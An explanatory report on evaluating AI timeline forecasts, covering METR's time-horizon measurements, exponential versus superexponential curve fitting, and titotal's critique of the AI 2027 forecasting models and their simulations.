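# Evaluating long-range AI timeline forecasts and doubling-time models fitted to historical data

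## What a timeline forecast is, and how fitting differs from projecting

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters make these estimates by surveying researchers, reading prediction markets, modelling the growth of computing power, or extending a measured trend. The last method became prominent in March 2025, when METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit, reported that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete had been doubling about every seven months. If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, forecasters can calculate when it will pass a chosen level, and many forecasts of automated programming use some version of this calculation.

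In 2025, a critic writing under the name titotal challenged the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Much of titotal's argument with its authors was about how badly a model can match past data before its forecasts lose their value. "Matching the data" can mean several operations that are easy to confuse.

### The milestone, the distribution and the headline year

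A forecast starts with a milestone, and the choice can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. In the same survey, the date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116. Trend-based forecasts often use a narrower milestone, the superhuman coder, which is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

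The forecast then assigns probabilities to the possible dates. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* contains three such distributions for the superhuman coder. Their medians, the dates by which each forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, are 2028, 2030 and 2033. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz attributes these, in that order, to Nikola Jurkovic, Eli Lifland and Schwarz's own forecasting group, FutureSearch. The ranges start in 2026 or 2027 and extend to 2040 in one case and beyond 2050 in the other two. Yet all the model-based forecasts had 2027 as one of the most likely years.

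These numbers are compatible. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later decades and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, even though the forecaster sees an 82% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. The cumulative probability passes 50% in 2029, so that year is the median. Timeline distributions usually have a median later than their mode. One reason, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that growth in computing power and human labour slows in the later years of the forecast, which spreads the uncertainty over more of them.

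A published scenario narrates one path through such a distribution. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his coauthors tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points, without specifying whether that meant the median or the mode, and then filled in details they knew to be individually unlikely. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic found the title odd because the forecasters' medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033, and one coauthor replied that each forecaster's modal year was roughly 2027.

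Newspapers later had the same problem. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several articles compared the group's old modal year with the date its new model gave when every input was set to its median, so part of the delay they reported came from comparing different statistics. The same post distinguishes a model's output from its author's overall view. Two versions of the 2025 model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because he allowed for the model being wrong. One remedy, recommended in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, is to publish two points of the distribution instead of one year, such as a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

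### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of these forecasts extend a trend in time horizons. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. Its 80% time horizon is the length it completes with 80% probability.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's original measurement. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a second or so. One task rated at eight hours is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used an average of the successful times as the length of each task. The AI systems then attempted the same tasks about eight times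 each, and each attempt was automatically scored as a success or a failure.

AI systems succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones, so for each system METR fits a curve that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure as tasks lengthen. The formula is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure chooses h and β. When t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls away. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4 to the power 1/β, which for β = 1 makes it a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

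The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. When an AI can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is based on the time a capable newcomer would need, such as a contractor who has never seen the code before. The same AI can have a very different horizon in another field of work.

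### From horizons to a doubling time

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's estimates, shown here with each model's release date: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On an ordinary chart, the early values would lie flat along the bottom. A logarithmic chart gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 4 to 8 minutes is as tall as the step from 4 to 8 hours, and steady doubling appears as a straight line.

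If the logarithms are to base 2, the slope of that line is the number of doublings per year, and its inverse is the doubling time. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold, or 7.5 doublings in 35 months, at 4.7 months per doubling. An estimate from two end points is fragile, and METR fits its line to all the leading models at once. Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and 143 days for the 2024 models alone. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks for the newer models, put the long-run figure at 196 days.

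A straight line on the logarithmic chart represents exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks and the line bends upward. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 7.4 doublings take 38 months, compared with 52 at a constant seven months. Logistic growth follows an S-curve that looks exponential early on, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. (METR's success curve uses the same function, but plots success against task length rather than ability against time.) Data from the early part of an S-curve contain almost no information about the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues therefore judged it essentially impossible to predict a plateau from horizons that showed no sign of levelling off.

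### Fit, projection, backcast and out-of-sample test

An invented series can show how the four operations differ. Suppose the best AI of each year has a horizon of 2, 4, 8, 20 and then 60 minutes.

| Year | Invented horizon (minutes) | Line fitted to all five points | Tripling every year, run from year 5 | Line fitted to years 1–3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 4 |
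| 3 | 8 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | 60 | 51 | 60 | 32 |
| 6 | none yet | 118 | 180 | 64 |

Fitting a curve means choosing its parameters so that it passes close to data already observed. The best-fitting straight line through the logarithms of all five points has a doubling time of 9.9 months and comes within 20% of every observation. Some of that closeness is automatic, because the line was chosen to be close to those same points.

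A projection extends the curve beyond the data. The same line gives 118 minutes for year 6 and reaches 167 hours, a working month, about 6.3 years after the last observation. Both figures depend on the trend continuing, which a good fit to the five points does not test.

A backcast runs a forecasting model in reverse. For example, a forecaster might believe, perhaps because of a new training method, that horizons now triple every year. Starting from year 5, this model projects 180 minutes in year 6 and a working month after 4.7 years. Run backward, it gives 0.7 minutes for year 1, when the observed value was 2. The backcast alone cannot show whether the tripling rate is wrong or growth sped up around year 4, in which case the rate is right for the present and wrong for the past.

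An out-of-sample test scores a model on data not used to build it. A forecaster in year 3 would have seen values of 2, 4 and 8 minutes, which fit yearly doubling perfectly, and would have projected 16 and 32 minutes for the next two years. The observed values were 20 and 60. A forecaster can run such a test by waiting for new data, or by withholding some of the existing data and fitting the model to the rest. Withheld data make a weaker test if the forecaster had already seen them when choosing the type of curve.

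METR checked its recent trend by extending it into the past and comparing it with measurements of older models. Its exploratory work had covered only models from 2023 onward, and its tasks were too long for older systems to complete. The team then added a set of very short tasks and measured GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the enlarged suite. The recent trend had a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 days for the whole period, a difference within the margin of error.

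### The arithmetic of a projection

Under exponential growth, the time to reach a threshold is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. That number is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the starting level. Growing from one hour to 167 hours therefore requires about 7.4 doublings, which would take about 52 months with a doubling time of seven months, or about 30 months with a doubling time of four.

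| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Threshold | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 months | 167 hours | 7.4 | 52 |
| 1 hour | 4 months | 167 hours | 7.4 | 30 |
| 30 minutes | 7 months | 167 hours | 8.4 | 59 |
| 1 hour | 7 months | 8 hours | 3.0 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 7 months | 2,000 hours | 11.0 | 77 |

The leading models had horizons of about an hour in early 2025, so the first row points to mid-2029 and the second to the second half of 2027.

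The three inputs do not matter equally. Halving the starting level adds one doubling to the wait, while changing the doubling time scales the whole wait. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a month. With a doubling time of 218 days, the wait is 4.8 years. Twice the doubling time would add another 4.8 years, but half the starting horizon would add only 0.6. For the same reason, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* states that even a tenfold error in the measured horizons would move the arrival date by only about two years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 while changing the doubling time by less than 10%.

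That reassurance weakens as the horizon approaches the threshold. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would take 35 months to reach a working month from the lower figure and 9 months from the upper one. The problem persists with newer models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

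The threshold is a judgement about what matters. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees start being useful to a company at about that point, and they counted it as 167 hours to include only working time. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about 2.3 doublings, or 16 months at the seven-month rate, because the 80% horizon is about five times shorter.

The calculation gives a single date, and a forecaster still has to put a distribution around it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how one forecaster did this for the end of 2026. The best measured time horizon was about five hours, and at slightly fewer than two doublings a year it would grow to somewhat under 20 hours. Because the recent trend looked faster, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

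Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data thousands of times and refitted the line each time to produce a distribution of forecast dates. Their central estimate for when AI would reach a one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval reflects noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models. It does not account for future changes in the trend or differences between test tasks and real work, which they considered the larger sources of uncertainty.

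## Curves fitted to past data

METR's two-year interval assumes that the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Other curves also pass close to the same points, and some give dates several years earlier or later.

### METR's straight line

In a paper released in March 2025, METR evaluated 13 AI systems, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used 11 of them for the trend. METR fitted the line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. Kwa and colleagues revised it to 207 days in the later conference version. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days.

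The slope of the fitted line was more certain than any single model's horizon, because most of the error in the horizon estimates is shared across models. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for an AI. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon rises, which shifts the line up without changing its slope much.

The line accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. METR also tried linear growth, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, but both fitted poorly. METR expected that anything more complex would be more likely to mislead than to predict accurately, because there were only 11 models and two parameters already gave a close fit.

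One candidate was a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. An ordinary exponential is a limiting case of this curve, so the double exponential can always fit at least as well, even if growth has never accelerated. METR also considered random-growth models that can reach infinity in finite time, like the economist David Roodman's model of the world economy, but noted that such models often give very uncertain forecasts.

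In 2026 METR still justified using an exponential by its comparison with linear and hyperbolic curves, although that comparison only covers models up to March 2025. The case for an exponential weakened a little in January 2026, when METR re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of tasks and the exponential fit slightly less closely than before (METR, 2026).

### How the window changes the slope

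The January revision gives doubling times for three periods. The table adds when, at each rate, successors to Claude Opus 4.5 would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. Claude Opus 4.5 is a November 2025 model with a measured horizon of 5.3 hours.

| Models released since | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks | Months from 5.3 to 167 hours |
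|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 32 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 21 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 14 |

The curve fitted to the long window reaches a one-month horizon in mid-2028, and the one fitted to the short window reaches it in early 2027. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the newer tasks, so the first row uses their old scores in both columns. The columns differ mostly because the tasks changed, but in both of them the doubling time shortens as the window narrows.

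A slope fitted to a short period is less precise than one fitted to a long period. If every point has the same error, the slope fitted to six models spread evenly over 14 months has a standard error about six times as large as the slope fitted to eleven models spread over six years. METR's early estimates show this effect. Its March 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 104 days for the 2024 models, and the conference version gave 143 days. The long-run doubling time changed by only five days between the two versions.

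A long window has a different weakness because it averages over any structural break (a lasting change in the process behind the trend). METR suggested that AI companies may have caused one around 2024, when they began training models to carry out long sequences of actions. That training might keep speeding up progress, or it might have given a one-time gain. METR recommended a formal test for a change of slope if the faster growth continued. Such a test has to account for analysts choosing the dates after noticing an apparent break, which makes chance variation look more significant than it is.

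More data should eventually show whether the latest acceleration is real, but the newest points are the least precise. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to answer the question.

The AI 2027 forecasters started their simulations with a recent doubling time of 4.5 months, or about 137 days. titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this treats a recent burst as the permanent rate. Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, also had fast and slow stretches around a steadier long-term trend. It is fair to object to certainty about the rate, since nobody could tell in early 2025 which rate would last, but this does not show that the long-run rate was the better guess. METR later estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, close to the forecasters' figure.

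### The superexponential curve

The forecasters also gave about 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Their write-up described this rule in words. To see what it implies, let the first doubling take a time T0, and let each later doubling take a fraction d of the time of its predecessor. This fraction is the doubling difficulty factor, here 0.9. The first n doublings together take

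t = T0 + d × T0 + d² × T0 + … + dⁿ⁻¹ × T0

This is a geometric series, and its sum is

t = T0 × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Solving for dⁿ gives

dⁿ = 1 − (1 − d)t/T0

and taking logarithms gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln(1 − (1 − d)t/T0) / ln d

The horizon at that time is the starting horizon H0 multiplied by 2ⁿ. Because 2 to the power (ln x / ln d) is the same as x to the power (ln 2 / ln d), the curve is

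H(t) = H0 × (1 − (1 − d)t/T0)^(ln 2 / ln d)

When d is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and so is the exponent. The horizon therefore grows without limit as the bracket shrinks towards zero. The bracket reaches zero at

t = T0 / (1 − d)

A doubling that begins at time t takes T0 − (1 − d)t. With T0 = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, this is 4.5 months minus a tenth of the time already elapsed, so the doubling time reaches zero after 45 months.

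AI 2027 starts its curve in 2025 at an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so the formula becomes H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58, where t is the number of months since the start.

| Doublings | Months elapsed | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 4.5 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 8.6 | 1 hour |
| 5 | 18.4 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | about 130 working years |
| 30 | 43.1 | about 134,000 working years |
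| no limit | 45 | infinite |

Exponential growth from the same starting point, with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, would reach 256 hours in month 45. For dates after month 45, the superexponential formula raises a negative number to a fractional power, so when titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, he got a complex number.

The infinity date does not depend on the starting horizon H0. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching 256 hours would take 36 more doublings. These would add more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each, but they add only 15 months on the superexponential curve, because it still reaches infinity by month 45. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, made this change in AI 2027's simulation. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because many runs did not use the superexponential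 curve.

T0 and the doubling difficulty factor, d, do matter. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 would move the infinity date from 45 months to 90, and lowering it to 0.85 would move the date to 30. The original model fixed d at exactly 0.9 in every run, which titotal considered one of its worst omissions. Lifland's updated version treats d as uncertain.

As titotal acknowledged, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date can still be a useful approximation over a limited range, and the AI 2027 model stops using it once the horizon passes a threshold. How well this defence works depends on the threshold. Jurkovic set the threshold for a superhuman coder at an 80% horizon of 1.5 months, about ten doublings from the start, and the tenth doubling takes 1.7 months. Lifland set it at ten years, which takes more than 16 doublings. By then the horizon is doubling about every 25 days, far faster than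 any rate in the data.

METR's poor result for a hyperbola is not much evidence against this curve. The simplest hyperbola, in which the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left before the infinity date, is the same formula with d = 0.5, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Data that rule out a curve that bends this sharply may still be consistent with one that bends gently.

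### Two curves through the same points

To test how much one could conclude from the data, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 80% horizons. The first was the superexponential formula with all its parameters free to vary. Its best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes and a first doubling time of 0.3855 years, with each doubling time 8.38% shorter than the last (d = 0.916). The second, which titotal named "quadexp", adds a squared term to the exponent of ordinary exponential growth. Its parameters were H0 = 9.5 minutes, A = 0.1 and B = 2.17. If the base is 2, which agrees with the dates titotal reports, the number of doublings after t years is 2.17t + 0.1t².

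Both curves have three parameters, and titotal found the difference in fit negligible. The horizons calculated from the published parameters are close before 2025 but far apart afterwards.

| Years from the 2025 starting point | Fitted superexponential | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
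| 1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 14.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 3 | 4.1 working months | 27 hours |
| 4 | 800 working years | 1.2 working months |
| 4.6 | infinite | 4.2 working months |

Over the six years of data, the curves never differ by more than about 15%, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. Within two years of the forecast's starting point, they differ by a factor of more than three, and before 2030 one reaches infinity while the other is at a few months. A forecaster needs a reason from outside the data to prefer one curve, such as a theory of why long tasks should become easier to master.

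The comparison is less discouraging for short forecasts. One year ahead, the two curves give 46 and 66 minutes, a difference too small to matter for many purposes. New measurements also quickly show which curve fits better.

### The price of extra parameters

A curve with as many adjustable parameters as data points can usually pass through every point exactly. It then fits the random errors in the measurements along with the trend, and tends to predict new points badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. Because a closer fit is not always better, they use penalties to decide whether an extra parameter is worth adding.

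A common penalty is the Akaike information criterion. For a least-squares fit to N points with k parameters, it is

AIC = N × ln(S/N) + 2k

where S is the sum of the squared errors. The lower score wins. An added parameter costs two points, so with METR's 11 models a third curve parameter has to reduce S by about 17% to pay for itself. The standard correction for small samples raises that to 38%. Under the same correction, a curve with six parameters would have to remove about 98% of the squared error that METR's two-parameter line leaves.

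By titotal's count, even a simplified version of AI 2027's superexponential curve has six parameters once it includes the speedup from AI help with research. The full version has nine, and the forecasters' preferred method adds about five more, for a total of about 14 parameters for a series of 11 points.

The forecasters set most of these parameters by judgement and adjusted none of them to match the 11 data points, however, so this is not strictly overfitting. The problem with having so many parameters is that a modeller can reach almost any date while keeping each one within its plausible range, and the data do little to constrain the choice. Some reply that all these factors affect AI progress, but titotal is not persuaded, because the model leaves out others that do too, including regulation, investment and the supply of training data.

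Penalizing complexity also doesn't help to choose between the two curves in the table above. Both have three parameters and fit the past data almost equally well, so any criterion that penalizes extra parameters gives them nearly the same score.

### Why a logistic ceiling stays hidden

The ceiling of a logistic curve is even harder to pin down. If E is the value that exponential growth would have reached by a given time and L is the ceiling, the logistic value is

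H = E / (1 + E/L)

While E is small compared with L, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves are nearly identical. The logistic curve falls 10% below the exponential only when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below only when it reaches half. The intervals around METR's horizon estimates commonly extend to twice the central estimate or more. With errors that large, nobody could distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 hours from one of 10,000 hours when the best model had a horizon of one hour. This is one reason METR does not fit a logistic curve.

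AI 2027's preferred method had this problem with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research engineering tasks, each with an eight-hour limit for human experts. The forecasters wanted to know when AI would score 1.5, their estimate of the best human performance. They fitted a logistic curve to past scores, but assumed a ceiling of 2.0, a third above that estimate, and fitted only the remaining parameters to the data.

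When titotal let the ceiling vary, the best-fitting curve had already almost reached its maximum, which was below the target of 1.5. On that curve, AI would never match the best human. Neither titotal nor the forecasters believed this, and one low point at the right-hand end of the data is poor evidence of a ceiling. But the result shows that the forecast date came from assuming a ceiling above 1.5.

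The forecasters tested ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the date hardly changed, but all of those ceilings are above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target. A sensitivity test is useful only if it includes values that could overturn the result.

The fitted curve also influenced the forecast less than its place in the method suggests. It gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027 for reaching the target, but in the simulation each forecaster entered their own interval. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland told titotal that the fit had "informed" these estimates. At first titotal called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the charge because a table in it listed the forecasters' own intervals. Even so, titotal thought most readers would assume that the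 curve was an input to the simulation.

### Six curves and their dates

At the end of the critique, titotal drew six curves that a forecaster could defend with METR's data and calculated when each would reach the two thresholds for a superhuman coder. All six use 80% horizons.

| Curve | Assumption | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time; the earliest models are too weak to count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
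| AI 2027 superexponential | Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI help speeds up research as well | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| "New normal" | The faster exponential growth of 2024–2025 continues; older data belong to an earlier trend | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth has been accelerating slowly since 2019 | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR exponential | The long-run doubling time continues | 2031 | 2035 |
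| "Last gasp" | Recent growth continues briefly, then stops at a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

The 10-hour ceiling is arbitrary, as titotal pointed out, and the six curves are not equally likely. Titotal endorsed none of them.

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80, or slightly more than six doublings. That difference moves the forecast date by about four years on METR's exponential, but by only about six months on the AI 2027 curve, because each doubling is much shorter than the last. Jurkovic and Lifland could therefore disagree widely about what a superhuman coder requires and still get similar dates from the superexponential part of their model.

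The list may exaggerate the uncertainty, since four of the six curves match only part of the record. The hyperexponential and "new normal" curves need a justification for leaving out early models, "last gasp" relies on the same recent growth, and the AI 2027 curve with median settings misses much of the historical data. The other two, quadexp and METR's exponential, follow the whole series. The superexponential curve that titotal fitted to all the points belongs with them, and its parameters put Jurkovic's 1.5-month threshold around the start of 2028 and Lifland's ten-year threshold late that year. Keeping only these three curves removes the dates in 2026 and 2027, and leaves a range of about three years for Jurkovic's threshold and more than six for Lifland's.

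## Simulation models of the path to automated coding

A simulation models the factors that drive progress, whereas a fitted curve predicts progress from the date alone. The simulation gives each factor a range of possible values and repeats the calculation thousands of times with different draws from those ranges. In April 2025, AI 2027 used two simulations to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One, called time-horizon extension, extends METR's trend to a threshold. The other, called benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AI masters a test of research engineering and adds the time needed to acquire abilities the test doesn't cover.

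### Extending the time horizon

The table lists the main inputs to time-horizon extension, with Lifland's values.

| Input | Median (80% range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes (no range) | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement, weighing measured rates between 2.5 and 7 months |
| Shape of growth | 45% exponential, 45% superexponential, 10% subexponential | Judgement |
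| 80% horizon of a superhuman coder | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judgement |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgement, informed by past price falls |
| Companies' internal lead over public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgement |
| Research speedup factor at the start | 1.1 (1.03 to 1.3) | Judgement |
| Research speedup factor with a superhuman coder | 8.5 (2.5 to 40) | Judgement |

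Only the starting horizon is a direct measurement. The doubling time is a compromise between several measurements, and the forecasters estimated the other inputs. In subexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before. Jurkovic assigned the three growth shapes probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and used a lower speedup factor of 5.5 for the superhuman coder.

The two forecasters differed most on the threshold. Lifland thought an AI would need to complete six-month tasks from real work at an AI company. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real projects, and because the people METR timed did not know the code. In one comparison, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. Jurkovic set the threshold at 1.5 months because the people METR timed failed so often on long tasks that their own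 horizon was only about 90 minutes. He reasoned that an AI might outperform them at many coding tasks well before it reached a horizon of years.

Each run of the simulation draws a value for every uncertain input and works out how many months of progress are needed at the 2024 pace. It then shortens that time to allow for AI help with research. If P is the number of months needed, m₀ the speedup factor at the start and m₁ the factor at the end, the factor after p months' worth of progress is

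m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^(p/P)

The forecasters attributed half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. AI help speeds up only the algorithmic half, so the simulation averages this factor with 1 to get the overall pace. It moves forward one day at a time until it has accumulated P months of progress. Integrating gives the same result in one step:

calendar time = 2P × (1 − ln((1 + m₁)/(1 + m₀)) / ln(m₁/m₀))

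With Lifland's medians of 1.1 and 8.5, the calendar time is 0.52P, so AI help cuts the wait almost in half.

The next table shows one run for each shape of growth, with every other input set to Lifland's median. The doubling time is 4.7 months, the median of a lognormal distribution with the range he entered. A lognormal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and has a long tail of high values on an ordinary scale.

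| Step | Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 doublings, from 15 minutes to 10 years | 39 months | 77 months | 177 months |
| Add 3.9 months for speed and cost | 43 | 81 | 180 |
| Apply the research speedup | 22 | 42 | 95 |
| Subtract the 1.2-month internal lead | 21 | 41 | 93 |
| Arrival, counting from April 2025 | January 2027 | September 2028 | 2033 or later |

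The last date is a lower limit because the model also slows progress after 2028, when the forecasters expected investment and hiring to grow more slowly. Across all the runs, Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. That median falls between the superexponential and exponential dates because the two shapes have equal weight. Rejecting the superexponential curve would move the median later by more than a year.

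### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave considerably more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation, which starts from a date when AI would reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench. The forecasters entered this date by hand.

Lifland guessed that an AI with that score would succeed at 60% of eight-hour tasks. He assumed that raising the required reliability from 60% to 80% would shorten the horizon by a factor of 3.5, which gave an 80% horizon of roughly 2.5 hours. He also guessed that horizons would by then be doubling every three months. The simulation extends this trend to a horizon of about half a working month, then adds the time needed to cross each further gap. The forecasters defined each milestone as strictly harder than the last so that they could add these times together.

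| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, well-specified projects | 18 months | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
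| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The gaps are given in months at the 2024 pace, before any research speedup. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027, and FutureSearch's was 2032. FutureSearch used the same saturation date as Lifland, so its larger gaps account for much of the difference between their forecasts. The simulation helps show where forecasters disagree. The largest difference, about a year, is over how well AI will work without constant feedback. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times.

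There is little evidence behind the gap estimates. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that removing repeated attempts would set AI progress back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work offers even less feedback, and then by 10% to 50% because long projects would already have taught some of the necessary skills. OpenAI's o3-mini model combined the three ranges into one of 0.8 to 45 months, which he thought seemed roughly right. In December 2025 he found a mistake in his reasoning about speed and cost. The corrected calculation gave 0.7 years from one set of data and 1.9 years from another, compared with the 6.9 months (about 0.6 years) he had used.

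Nobody can yet check most of these numbers. The forecasters acknowledged that no existing benchmark could show when AI crosses the later gaps, and that AI would have mastered all the relevant current ones by then. titotal also found an inconsistency among the estimates. Lifland's figure for large codebases assumed that horizons would be doubling every three months at that stage, but in the superexponential runs they would already be doubling every 1.2 months.

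The two simulations are sensitive to different assumptions. In the benchmarks and gaps simulation, the horizon has to double only about five times after RE-Bench saturation. At a starting rate of three months per doubling, that takes 15 months with exponential growth and 12 with superexponential growth. In the time-horizon extension simulation, the difference between the two curves is 38 months. The forecasters could therefore reply to critics of the superexponential curve that their preferred method, benchmarks and gaps, hardly relied on it. But that method depends heavily on the research speedup, and according to titotal, removing the speedup would delay Lifland's median by four years.

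### The 15-nanosecond test

In the best-known test of time-horizon extension, a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder barely moved. According to titotal, this showed that the superexponential curve would put that date within a few years regardless of what AI could do today.

The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be at a much earlier and flatter point on the same curve, so the whole curve should shift later. On the forecasters' superexponential curve, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would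 take about 160 years.

This is a good defence of the curve. The test described a world in which AI was almost useless but was improving as fast as it did in 2025, so a strange forecast for that world is a weak objection. However, the published code did not link the two inputs, so a user who changed the starting horizon had to know to change the doubling time too.

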